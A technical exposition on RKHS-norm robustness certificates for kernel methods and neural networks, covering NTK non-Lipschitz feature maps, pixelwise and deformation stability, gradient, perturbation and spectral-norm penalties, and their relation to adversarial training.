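Treating kernel distance as input distance produces false robustness certificates. For two points with opposite labels under the Laplace kernel, dividing the margin by the norm gives 0.56 when the points are 1 apart and 0.22 when they are 0.1 apart, but the decision boundary is only 0.5 and 0.05 away. Converting these kernel distances to input distances gives valid radii of 0.17 and 0.024.

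The neural tangent kernel (NTK) has the same defect. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that the feature map of the two-layer ReLU NTK is not Lipschitz, and that its RKHS contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. This happens because the first layer is trained, so the features include each ReLU unit's gradient with respect to its incoming weights. That gradient is proportional to the input when the unit is active and zero when it is not. Rotating the input by a small angle θ switches a share θ/π of the randomly initialised units on or off. Each switch changes the features by an amount that does not shrink with θ, so the squared kernel distance grows like θ and the distance like √θ. For unit-length inputs, an angle of 0.01 radians gives a kernel distance of 0.081, about eight times the input distance. At 0.0001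 radians, the kernel distance is about 80 times the input distance.

Their replacement bound for this kernel is

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖x′‖) ‖x − x′‖) + 2‖x − x′‖.

For an input of length 1 with a normalised margin of 0.1, this guarantees a radius of only 0.007. Halving the normalised margin reduces the radius to 0.002, because at small distances the radius depends on the square of the normalised margin. Their bound for deeper convolutional networks also contains the square root.

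One way to recover a Lipschitz feature map is to train only the output weights. The resulting kernel, κ₁, is more stable than the NTK because it is non-expansive, but its function space is smaller, so it can fit fewer functions. An even function on the unit sphere in p dimensions is guaranteed to belong to the NTK's space if it has p/2 bounded derivatives, while the same guarantee for the smoother κ₁ requires p/2 + 1.

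The other is to use a smooth activation. Bietti and Mairal show that the NTK's feature map is then Lipschitz on the unit sphere, and they give a formula for the constant. For the softplus activation log(1 + eᵘ), a smooth relative of ReLU, the formula gives about 1.1. (The paper has 1.75, apparently because its Gaussian averages omit the factor 1/√(2π).)

Even the square-root guarantee applies only to functions in the NTK's RKHS, and a finite ReLU network is generally not in that space. Bietti and Mairal suggest that this mismatch may contribute to adversarial instability, but they do not test the idea.

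### Pixelwise perturbations

The guaranteed radius is a Euclidean length, but many attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, each image has 3,072 values. If an attacker may change every value by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can reach

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

The normalised margin must exceed 1.74 to rule out every such attack, which means a norm below 0.58 for an example with margin 1. A guaranteed Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers pixelwise changes of only about 2.3/255. The gap widens with resolution, since the same pixelwise limit of 8/255 permits a Euclidean change of 12.2 in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

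The converted bound is a worst case that not every function reaches. For a linear function wᵀx, a pixelwise change of ε can move the output by at most ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. This equals the converted bound, ε√3072 ‖w‖, only if all the weights have the same magnitude. If the function depends on a single pixel value, the output moves by at most ε‖w‖, about 55 times less than the converted bound. Pixelwise stability therefore depends on the sum of the absolute input sensitivities, which the RKHS norm controls only loosely. For this reason, Bietti and colleagues describe the pixelwise versions of their penalties as heuristic.

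A network can also be safe against pixelwise attacks but not against Euclidean ones. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1 can change a single colour value from 0 to 1, which is far more than a pixelwise limit of 8/255 allows.

### A large norm does not imply instability

If Φ is non-expansive and a perturbation of length r flips a prediction with margin m, the function's RKHS norm must be at least m/r. A function whose predictions flip under small perturbations therefore has a large norm relative to the margin. A large norm does not imply instability, however, because the norm also grows with features of the function that barely affect its stability.

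Take functions of period 2π on a line, with the squared norm

‖f‖² = (1/π) ∫ (f(t)² + f″(t)²) dt

over one period. This is a periodic Sobolev space of order 2. The function f(t) = sin(ωt)/ω has slope cos(ωt), which never exceeds 1 in absolute value, whatever the whole number ω. Its second derivative is −ω sin(ωt), so its norm is √(ω² + 1/ω²), or roughly ω.

| Frequency ω | Largest value | Steepest slope | RKHS norm |
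|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

The norm still gives a valid limit, because the slope of any function in this space is at most about 1.06 times its norm. But at ω = 100, that limit is 106 times the true slope. At a peak of the wave, the guaranteed radius is about 0.0001, while the nearest sign change is 0.016 away.

Adding this wave to a stable classifier with well-separated scores would change each score by at most 0.01 but could raise the norm by almost 100. In a Sobolev space of order s, the norm of such a wave grows like ωˢ⁻¹. Under Hou and colleagues' description of the NTK, s is about 1,537 for small colour images, so even a high-frequency wave with a small amplitude can have an enormous norm.

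Bietti and colleagues observed a related pattern in networks trained with PGD. As adversarial training got stronger, the largest change in output they found near training examples fell, while the product of spectral norms, which indicates an upper bound on the RKHS norm, rose. A classifier may therefore be stable around the data without having a small norm, because the norm also depends on variation in regions that contain no natural images.

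### Shifts and deformations

Small shifts, rotations and changes of scale usually leave an image's class unchanged, but they can produce a large Euclidean distance. For example, shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. If black is 0 and white is 1, the distance between the two images is √2 times the length of either, though they look alike. The Euclidean bound then allows f to change by up to √2 ‖f‖‖x‖. Since |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖‖x‖, the bound cannot rule out a change in the decision.

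For the multilayer kernel, pooling makes a better bound possible. Let τ(u) be the displacement at location u, so that the deformed image is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). The largest displacement is ‖τ‖∞, and ‖∇τ‖∞ measures how quickly the displacement varies from place to place. A pure shift has ∇τ = 0. Enlarging the image by about 5% gives ‖∇τ‖∞ = 0.05, and rotating it by 5 degrees gives about 0.09. Bietti and Mairal prove that whenever ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2,

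‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁‖τ‖∞ + C₂‖∇τ‖∞)‖x‖.

By the stability inequality, the prediction changes by at most ‖f‖ times the right-hand side. If that product is below the margin, the decision cannot flip.

C₁ governs sensitivity to shifts. Extracting patches, applying the kernel mapping and pooling give the same result whether the image is shifted before or after these operations. Shifting the input therefore only shifts the final map, which the last pooling step has blurred with a Gaussian of width σₙ. A wider blur reduces the effect of a shift, and for images C₁ is about 5/σₙ in the proof. With σₙ equal to 10 pixels, a one-pixel shift can move Φ(x) by at most half the norm of x, and beyond two pixels the bound no longer constrains the decision.

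C₂ controls sensitivity to uneven displacement, where neighbouring locations move by different amounts. Deforming before patch extraction and pooling then gives a slightly different result from deforming afterwards. Each layer adds an error proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞, so C₂ grows like n + 1, where n is the number of layers. C₂ also grows with patch size. For images, the proof gives growth of order β³ if each patch extends at most β times the width of the previous layer's pooling.

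At these rates, C₂ is smaller for a network with many layers and small patches than for one with a few layers and large patches. For example, if each layer widens the pooling by a factor β, a network can widen it 64-fold with six layers at β = 2 or two layers at β = 8. If we take the rates literally, C₂ is proportional to 7 × 2³ = 56 in the first design and to 3 × 8³ = 1,536 in the second.

A feature map could also be stable because it discards nearly all of the image. Bietti and Mairal rule this out by showing that the norm of Φ(x) is at least that of the image after all the pooling blurs, so Φ(x) keeps the coarse structure that dominates natural images. The stability bound assumes that the camera has already blurred the image slightly. Without this blur, a single filter tuned to a very fine pattern would give an unstable function in the RKHS, and Φ would have to be unstable too.

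They tested the predictions on handwritten digits by comparing distances in the feature space of the exact two-layer kernel. The distance between a digit and its deformed version grew almost linearly with the size of the deformation. Coarser subsampling and wider pooling in the last layer reduced the additional distance caused by shifts, while larger patches made the features less stable. On average, digits with different labels were further apart than different examples of the same digit, which were further apart than small deformations of one image. On this dataset, a function could therefore separate the classes without reacting strongly to small deformations. But if two slightly deformed versions of an image have different labels, separating them by a fixed margin requires a large norm.

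The NTK of a ReLU convolutional network also has a weaker guarantee for deformations. The leading term in Bietti and Mairal's bound grows with the square root of ‖∇τ‖∞, so halving a small deformation reduces the bound by only about 30%. In their comparison on digit images, distances also grew faster for small deformations under the NTK than under the kernel obtained by training only the last layer.

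## Penalties that stand in for the norm

Nobody can compute the RKHS norm of a deep network, so training must penalise a computable lower or upper bound instead. Lower bounds come from running the network on chosen inputs, and upper bounds come from its weight matrices.

### Narrowing the search for the norm

In any Hilbert space, the norm is the answer to a maximisation problem:

‖f‖ = sup ⟨f, u⟩ over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1,

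where sup is the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no such u gives more than ‖f‖, and u = f/‖f‖ gives exactly that. The set of candidates has infinitely many dimensions, so no search can cover it. But searching a smaller set can only lower the maximum, so every subset of candidates gives a lower bound.

One natural subset consists of weighted sums of the feature vectors Φ(x₁), …, Φ(xₘ) of some example inputs. The maximum over these is √(vᵀK⁻¹v), where K is the kernel matrix of the examples and v lists the network's outputs on them. This is the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant of those outputs, and it approaches ‖f‖ as the examples fill the input space. However, computing K is slow because the multilayer kernel compares every location in one image with every location in the other. For two 32 × 32 images, that is about a million pairs of locations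 in the first layer alone. Bietti and Mairal used only two layers to keep the exact kernel tractable, even in their experiments on small digit images.

Bietti and colleagues avoid computing the kernel by using differences Φ(x′) − Φ(x). The inner product of f with such a difference is f(x′) − f(x), which takes two runs of the network to compute. The length of the difference is at most ‖x′ − x‖, because Φ is non-expansive.

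### Perturbations and gradients

Take x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The difference Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) then has length at most 1, so it is an allowed choice of u, and

‖f‖ ≥ ‖f‖_δ, where ‖f‖_δ = sup f(x + δ) − f(x) over all x and all ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The adversarial perturbation penalty is ‖f‖_δ². In the 2019 paper, the inequality between ‖f‖_δ and ‖f‖ has a stray square on ‖f‖_δ, which would make it false. For a linear function with a weight vector of length 3, under the linear kernel, the norm ‖f‖ and the largest change ‖f‖_δ are both 3, but ‖f‖_δ² is 9. The conference slides by Bietti and colleagues give the bound without the square.

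If the perturbation δ may have length up to ε, the output changes by at most ε‖f‖. When x ranges over the whole space, the choice of ε makes no real difference, because the output of these networks scales with the input, so enlarging x and δ together enlarges the change in the same proportion. The choice matters when x comes from a fixed set of images.

Dividing the change in output by the distance between the inputs gives another lower bound,

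‖f‖ ≥ (f(x′) − f(x)) / ‖x′ − x‖.

The largest such ratio is the Lipschitz constant. As x′ approaches x from the direction of steepest increase, the ratio becomes the length of the gradient, so

‖f‖ ≥ sup ‖∇f(x)‖ over all x.

Taking this limit does not lower the supremum, because the change in the network's output along a straight line cannot exceed the largest gradient norm times the line's length. The output-gradient penalty is the square of this supremum. For pixelwise perturbations, Bietti and colleagues replace the gradient's Euclidean norm with the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

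The perturbation bound and the gradient bound both equal the Lipschitz constant when taken over the whole input space. Even a perfect search would therefore find only this constant, and the RKHS norm can be far larger, as it is for a high-frequency wave with a small amplitude.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Practical versions of both penalties therefore rely on a search for points near the available examples where the network's output changes rapidly.

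A small network shows how the two penalties differ in practice:

f(x) = 0.5·relu(2x₁) + 2·relu(0.5x₂).

The factors cancel, so f(x) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). Where both coordinates are positive, the gradient is (1, 1), and its length, √2 ≈ 1.41, is the Lipschitz constant. At the point (3, −0.1), only the first unit is active, so the gradient has length 1. But the perturbation δ ≈ (0.71, 0.71) activates the second unit and raises the output by 1.31. So a finite perturbation can reach steeper regions near an example. Conversely, if an example lies on a ramp with slope 10 and width 0.02, the gradient is 10, but crossing the ramp changes the output by at most 0.2.

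Penalising a gradient requires differentiating it with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass through the first. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this method in 1991 as double backpropagation and applied it to the gradient of the training loss.

Similar penalties stabilise generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a discriminator network learns to tell real samples from generated ones. Bietti and colleagues interpret these penalties as making the discriminator measure the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance between the real and generated distributions.

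### A training step

For a single-output network, one update with the adversarial perturbation penalty goes as follows:

1. For each input x in the mini-batch, take five gradient steps on δ that increase f(x + δ). Whenever δ becomes longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
2. Compare the changes f(x + δ) − f(x) across the mini-batch, and keep the example x̂ and perturbation δ̂ with the largest change.
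3. Holding x̂ and δ̂ fixed, backpropagate through (f(x̂ + δ̂) − f(x̂))² to obtain its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Multiply this gradient by λ, add it to the gradient of the training loss, and update the weights.

Holding δ̂ fixed is valid if the search has found the true maximum. The best perturbation depends on the weights, but near a maximum a small shift in δ̂ has no first-order effect on the value being maximised. The output-gradient penalty needs no search over δ. One computes ‖∇f(x)‖ for every example in the mini-batch and backpropagates through the largest norm.

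With several classes, the penalty is the sum of the squared maxima of the classes' score functions. Each class needs its own search for a worst example, so five search steps for each of ten classes take 50 forward and backward passes per mini-batch before each weight update.

Steps 1 to 3 do not use labels, so the mini-batch may include unlabelled inputs. Adversarial training, by contrast, perturbs labelled examples to raise the loss. Including unlabelled inputs could help where labels are scarce but raw data are plentiful, since each input is another place to look for steep slopes.

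Each practical shortcut weakens the bound. In the two-unit network, the Lipschitz constant is 1.41. If the mini-batch contains only the point (3, −0.1), the largest possible change for ε = 1 is 1.31. Gradient ascent from δ = 0 reaches a change of only 1, because the gradient there is (1, 0), so every step goes along x₁ and the search ends at δ = (1, 0). Sampling mini-batches at random also lowers the maximum. With 1,000 training examples and batches of 128, the steepest example appears in only about one batch in eight.

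Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tested how much steepness a search near the data misses. They trained a small ReLU classifier on points in a plane. The largest gradient at a training point was 135.8, and the largest in a dense sample of a million points across the whole square was 144.2. They attribute the close match to the function being steepest at the decision boundary, which runs close to the training points. They also tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network whose blocks add their input to their output, on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs. They blended the 1,000 images with the largest gradients. The blends had larger gradients than ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two.

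These results suggest that a maximum over data is a fair estimate of a network's steepness near natural inputs. But Khromov and Singh trained their networks without penalising gradients. A gradient penalty can flatten the function at the training examples and leave it steep between them, which may make the maximum a less reliable estimate.

### Deformations and tangent vectors

A one-pixel shift can move an image a long way in Euclidean distance, so a search limited to short perturbations may never reach the shifted image. Bietti and Mairal's stability bound for an image x_τ, deformed by displacements τ(u), gives a lower bound for this case. It limits the length of Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x) to a number r that depends on the deformation and on the length of x. Dividing the difference by r gives an allowed choice of u, so ‖f‖ ≥ (f(x_τ) − f(x))/r. If the images and the deformations are bounded, a single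 r covers them all and can be absorbed into the penalty weight λ. Training therefore does not need the constants in the stability bound. The deformation penalty is

‖f‖_τ² = sup (f(x_τ) − f(x))² over inputs x and a chosen set of deformations.

For handwritten digits, Bietti and colleagues apply 32 random deformations to each image in a mini-batch and keep the largest change in each class score. This random search takes no gradient steps, so it too may miss the worst case. They use average pooling in these networks because the stability bound assumes linear pooling, and the common practice of taking the maximum over a neighbourhood is not linear.

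For very small deformations, the penalty becomes a condition on the gradient. If α scales the displacement, then to first order

x(u − ατ(u)) ≈ x(u) + α t(u), with t(u) = −τ(u)·∇x(u).

Here ∇x(u) is the rate at which brightness changes across the image, and the image t is called a tangent vector. The network's output changes by about α⟨∇f(x), t⟩, so the limiting penalty is the squared slope of f along t. With several deformations, one adds the squared slopes along their tangent vectors (Bietti and colleagues use 30 per digit) and takes the largest sum over the examples. This approximately recovers tangent propagation, which Simard and colleagues described in 1998.

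The approximation is good only while the displacement is much smaller than the finest detail in the image. If a sinusoidal stripe pattern repeats every four pixels, the tangent estimate of the image shifted by a tenth of a pixel has an error of about 1% of the image's length. Shifting the image by a whole pixel raises the error to 115%.

The tangent penalty constrains a network much less than the output-gradient penalty because it discourages steepness only along input changes that should leave the class the same. The output-gradient penalty discourages steepness in every direction, including those in which a classifier must change its output to separate the classes. To use the tangent penalty, someone has to choose the input changes in advance, which is easy for digits but harder for data such as protein sequences.

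### Capping the norm through the weights

The layer-by-layer argument that bounds the norm of a convolutional network gives an inequality of the form

‖f‖ ≤ ω(‖W₁‖, …, ‖W_L‖),

where ‖Wₗ‖ is the spectral norm of layer l and ω increases with each of them. Bietti and Mairal's version uses the sum of squared weights for the first layer, but that sum is at most the rank of the matrix times its squared spectral norm, so limiting the spectral norm limits it too. Training does not need a formula for ω, because lowering any spectral norm lowers the bound.

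The spectral penalty adds λ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖² to the loss. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) introduced this penalty in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* to make networks less sensitive to small changes in test inputs. They compute it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by W and then by Wᵀ. Each round stretches v most along the leading singular direction, so v turns towards it.

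The first layer of the two-unit network has a weight matrix W with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One round from v = (1, 1) gives (4, 0.25), which is within 4 degrees of the leading direction (1, 0), and a second round brings it within a quarter of a degree. One round per weight update was enough in Yoshida and Miyato's experiments, because the weights change little between updates and each round starts from the previous v.

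The gradient of σ²/2 is σuvᵀ, where σ is the largest singular value and u and v are its left and right unit singular vectors. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, this gradient has a single non-zero entry, so a step of size 0.1 shrinks the 2 to 1.8 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Weight decay would shrink both entries by a tenth. Yoshida and Miyato argue that shrinking all the weights by the same proportion may make the network lose information about its input, and that the spectral penalty largely avoids this.

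One can also require every weight matrix's spectral norm to be at most τ (here a number, not a displacement). After each gradient step, the projection method computes each weight matrix's singular value decomposition, U diag(σ₁, σ₂, …)Vᵀ, and replaces every singular value above τ with τ. This gives the closest matrix that satisfies the limit, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

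When Bietti and colleagues imposed the final limit from the start, the training loss hardly fell. They therefore start with a looser limit and tighten it:

τₜ = τ(1 + exp(−t/κ)).

The limit is 2τ at the start of training, 1.37τ after κ epochs (passes through the training set) and 1.05τ after 3κ epochs. κ was two epochs in the experiments on small datasets and 50 in the experiments on adversarial robustness. Across eleven layers, the initial limits allow a product of spectral norms 2¹¹ = 2,048 times larger than the final limits do, so the network can fit the data much more freely early in training.

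Rescaling enforces a limit β on ‖W‖ with less computation than truncation. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) divides the whole matrix by max(1, ‖W‖/β), which requires only power iteration. With β = 1, this turns the diagonal entries 2 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.25, while truncation gives 1 and 0.5. Parseval networks (Cissé and colleagues, 2017) constrain the weight matrices to have orthogonal rows, which keeps all the singular values close together.

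### Reshaped filters and full convolutions

A convolutional layer's "weight matrix" can mean either its reshaped filters or the matrix of the full convolution. A layer with a input channels, b output channels and k × k filters has bak² weights. Yoshida and Miyato arrange them in a matrix with b rows and ak² columns, which maps one patch to the outputs at one location. Bietti and colleagues truncate the singular values of the same reshaped matrix. The full convolution maps a whole image to a whole output map, and its norm determines how much the layer can amplify a perturbation.

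The full convolution's norm is at least as large as the reshaped matrix's. If an image is black except for the patch that the reshaped matrix stretches most, the outputs at that patch's location alone reach the matrix's norm, and the outputs at neighbouring locations can only add to the length.

The full norm can also be larger, because each pixel belongs to up to k² overlapping patches. A 3 × 3 blur filter with all nine weights equal to 1/9 leaves a uniform image unchanged (ignoring the edges), and its full norm is 1. The reshaped matrix maps a patch of nine ones, which has length 3, to the single value 1, and its norm is only 1/3. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) gives the general case, in which all weights equal ε and there are c input and c output channels. The full norm is then εck², whereas the reshaped matrix has norm εck.

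*Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves that the ratio never exceeds k, both for the reshaping above and for three other ways of arranging the weights in a matrix. It uses k times the smallest of the four norms as an upper bound on the full norm. Its figures for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet imply that the full norm of the 3 × 3 layers was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the norm of Yoshida and Miyato's matrix. The bound exceeded the full norm by at most about 55% in those layers and by about 80% in the first layer, which has 7 × 7 filters.

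The exact value can also be computed. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, show that a convolution with wrap-around edges acts on each spatial frequency separately. For each frequency, the Fourier coefficients of the filters form a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The singular values of all these matrices together are those of the full convolution. Alternatively, *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) runs power iteration on the full convolution, replacing the two matrix multiplications with a convolution and a transposed convolution.

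After truncation, the filter of a full convolution may extend over the whole image, a problem that does not arise with the reshaped matrix. Sedghi and colleagues set the weights outside the original k × k window to zero, which may push the norm above the limit again. One could alternate truncation and zeroing until the filter fits the window and the norm is within the limit, but they found that a single round often brought the norm close to the limit. In their test on small colour images, projecting the full convolution at every step took about a quarter less time on a graphics processor than projecting the reshaped matrix, and both reached the same best accuracy.

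Limiting the reshaped norm still limits the RKHS norm, because the matrix for each position in the filter window is a block of the reshaped matrix and cannot have a larger spectral norm than the whole. Only the constant in the bound changes, by an amount that depends on the filter size. Treating τ as a limit on how much a layer can amplify a perturbation is risky, since for 3 × 3 filters the true limit may be as high as 3τ.

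### How loose the product of spectral norms is

A layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU does not increase that distance. The Lipschitz constant of a network is therefore at most ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖⋯‖W_L‖. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) states this bound for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product is easier to interpret than ω, but it does not bound the RKHS norm of a nonlinear network.

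For the network f(x) = 0.5·relu(2x₁) + 2·relu(0.5x₂), the first layer has spectral norm 2 and the output weights (0.5, 2) have length √4.25 ≈ 2.06. Their product is 4.12, almost three times the true Lipschitz constant of 1.41. The product is too large because it combines the largest amplification of each layer, and no input direction receives both. The first layer amplifies x₁ most, while the output layer gives the most weight to the unit fed by x₂.

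The looseness in this example comes from the choice of weights, not from the function they define. Setting all four non-zero weights to 1 gives the same function, and the product becomes 1 × 1.41, which is exact. This change also lowers the spectral penalty, because the sum of squared spectral norms falls from 8.25 to 3. Training with the penalty can therefore remove some of the looseness by itself.

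Rescaling does not always help. Consider a narrow triangular spike on a line,

g(x) = a[relu(x + s) − 2·relu(x) + relu(x − s)],

which rises with slope a, falls with slope −a and is zero elsewhere. However one rescales the units, the product of the two layers' norms is at least 4a, four times the true Lipschitz constant.

The errors multiply with depth. If each of eleven layers has a spectral norm of 1.2, the product of the norms, which is the guaranteed limit on the network's slope, is about 7.4. If the 1.2 refers to reshaped 3 × 3 filters, the full convolutions may have norms of up to 3.6, and the guaranteed limit rises to about 1.3 million.

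Scaman and Virmaux explain why the true value is usually much lower. The product is exact only if each activation layer passes the most amplified direction of one layer to the most sensitive direction of the next. In an idealised case, where these directions are random and each layer has one dominant singular value, every activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π, so with five weight layers the product is about 100 times too large. In real networks the directions are not independent and the other singular values matter, so the reduction is smaller.

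Khromov and Singh could estimate the true value for the classifier with two-dimensional inputs. It was 144.2, while the product was 389.1. For a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, their upper bound exceeded the largest gradient they measured by about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

The product is still popular because it takes little computation. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several computable bounds for fully connected networks and calls the product the worst of them. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the looseness partly to how little information the product uses about the activation. The bound holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including the absolute value, whose slope can be −1, whereas the slope of ReLU is always 0 or 1.

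*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) avoids multiplying norms by running power iteration on the whole network at a given input. This gives the exact local sensitivity at that input but does not cap the sensitivity at other inputs, so the method belongs with the lower-bound penalties.

### Using bounds from both sides

A lower-bound penalty can stay small while the norm grows, because the function can change sharply in regions the search does not cover. Suppose the spike g has half-width s = 0.1 and the training points are at −1 and 1. The gradient is zero at both points and no perturbation of size 0.5 reaches the spike, so the perturbation and gradient penalties are zero for every a, however steep the spike is. A limit on the weights does constrain the steepness. If the product of the two layers' norms is at most 4, the slope cannot exceed 1.

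A limit on the weights has the opposite weakness. It applies everywhere, but a loose limit has little effect near the data. If the eleven spectral norms multiply to 7.4 and the margin is 1, the limit guarantees safety only against perturbations shorter than about 0.14. Guaranteeing a slope of at most 1 would require a product of 1 or less. Because the layers' most amplified directions rarely line up, the actual slope would then probably be far below 1, and the network might be unable to separate the classes by a useful margin.

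Bietti and colleagues therefore combine the two, for instance by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖_δ² subject to ‖Wₗ‖ ≤ τ for every layer.

The limit τ can then be loose enough for the network to fit its data while still ruling out extreme functions, such as a very steep spike. The penalty reduces the slopes that remain near the examples, where the limit alone is too coarse. The true norm lies between the two bounds, so lowering both narrows the range of values it can take, while lowering only one leaves the other end free.

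Several lower bounds can be combined for the same reason. The perturbation penalty covers all short changes to an image and the deformation penalty covers larger changes of particular kinds, so each can measure variation that the other does not. A weighted sum of the two squared quantities is still at most a constant times ‖f‖².

There is no proof that the combination keeps the norm smaller than a single well-tuned penalty would. It also adds a setting, and λ and τ must be tuned together because they interact. If τ is very small, the network is already so flat that the penalty has no further effect, and if τ is very large, the limit never constrains the network. Bietti and colleagues choose the pair by a grid search on held-out examples, which takes a lot of computation and, when labels are scarce, uses up examples that could have been used for training.

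## How norm penalties relate to adversarial training

Adversarial training and a norm penalty both make a function less sensitive to its input. To compare them, take ε‖f‖ as the penalty, without the square, so that ε has the same role in both objectives. The penalised objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ε‖f‖,

and the robust objective, which adversarial training minimises, is

(1/n) Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

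The norm-penalised objective can equal the adversarial training objective for one loss, if the attacker perturbs features instead of inputs. In most other cases the adversarial training objective is smaller, and minimising it can leave the norm large.

### An exact match for the hinge loss

Support vector machines (SVMs), a standard type of kernel classifier, use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The loss is zero when the margin y f(x) is at least 1, and below that it rises by one for each unit the margin falls.

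Suppose an attacker adds a vector u of length at most ε to the features Φ(x). The prediction becomes f(x) + ⟨f, u⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the added term lies between −ε‖f‖ and ε‖f‖, and the choice u = −yεf/‖f‖ does the most harm, lowering the margin by exactly ε‖f‖. A misclassified example has a margin below zero, so it is already on the sloping part of the loss, and its worst loss is

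L(y, f(x)) + ε‖f‖.

The same holds for any margin up to 1. For larger margins, part of the attack only reduces the margin towards 1, which doesn't change the loss. At a margin of 1 + ε‖f‖ or more, the attack adds nothing to the loss.

In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) extended this identity to a whole training set. Their attacker can perturb all n examples, provided the lengths of the perturbations add up to at most nε. This raises the summed loss by at most nε‖f‖. If at least one example is misclassified, the attacker can achieve that maximum by perturbing only that example, by the full length nε. After division by n, the worst average loss equals the penalised objective for every f, so the two training problems have the same solutions. Standard SVMs penalise ‖f‖² instead of ‖f‖, but this only changes the penalty weight that gives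 a particular solution.

The norm penalty matches the worst-case loss in general only if the attacker can share one perturbation budget across all examples. Take ε = 0.5, a function of norm 2 and three examples with margins 3, 0.8 and −0.4. The average hinge loss is 0.53, and the penalty raises it to 1.53. An attacker who spends the total budget of 1.5 on the misclassified example also reaches 1.53. An attacker limited to 0.5 per example reaches only 1.2, because perturbing the first example leaves its hinge loss at zero. Bietti and colleagues describe the equivalence as applying to a separate perturbation set around each point, but equality then requires every margin to be at most 1.

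The other condition is that the data are not separable, meaning that every function in the RKHS, with or without a constant offset, misclassifies some training example. The Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct points, so with this kernel the penalised objective is only an upper bound. In the earlier example, two oppositely labelled points at distance 1 have an interpolant of norm 2.25. If the attacker's total budget is 0.2, the penalised objective selects this interpolant, which has margins of 1. Multiplying it by 1.82 or more leaves a margin of at least 1 after any allowed attack, so the robust loss is zero for every such multiple, however large its norm.

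### Attacks on inputs

Adversarial training perturbs inputs, and for these attacks an inequality replaces the equivalence. Call a loss 1-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than the prediction does. The hinge loss and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) both qualify. If Φ is non-expansive and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, then

L(y, f(x + δ)) ≤ L(y, f(x)) + |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L(y, f(x)) + ε‖f‖.

Averaging over the examples shows that the robust objective never exceeds the penalised one, so a norm penalty lowers an upper bound on the robust loss. Adversarial training lowers the robust loss directly but does not limit the norm.

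If Φ stretches distances, as it does for the Laplace kernel, the bound must replace ε with the largest feature-space distance that an input perturbation of length ε can produce. Xu and colleagues give an extreme case, a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Any two different inputs are then √2 apart in feature space, so protection against short feature perturbations doesn't protect against even the smallest input perturbation. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training set, but it assigns the same class to every new input.

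### Why the two objectives diverge

An input perturbation can only move Φ(x) to the feature vector of another input. These vectors form a thin curved surface in a space that usually has infinitely many dimensions, and the most harmful direction, −yf, generally points away from it. For kernels that depend only on distance, the best attack on the input is never stronger than the best attack in a feature-space ball of matching radius, and it can be weaker. Xu and colleagues claim in an appendix that the two are equally strong, but the function f = Φ(x) is a counterexample. Its value is 1 at x and lower everywhere else, so no input perturbation raises it above 1. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and input perturbations of length up to 0.5, the matching feature ball has radius 0.485, and a perturbation within it raises the value to 1.485.

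Adversarial training acts only within distance ε of labelled examples, while the RKHS norm ‖f‖ depends on the whole function. Like the adversarial perturbation penalty, adversarial training can therefore miss a steep spike between the training points. Bietti and colleagues warn that it may favour a low training loss and local stability while ‖f‖ grows.

Finally, adversarial training penalises the norm less on examples that the function already fits well. The table shows how much the worst feature perturbation adds to the loss on one example when ε‖f‖ = 0.5.

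| Margin before the attack | Added hinge loss | Added logistic loss | Norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

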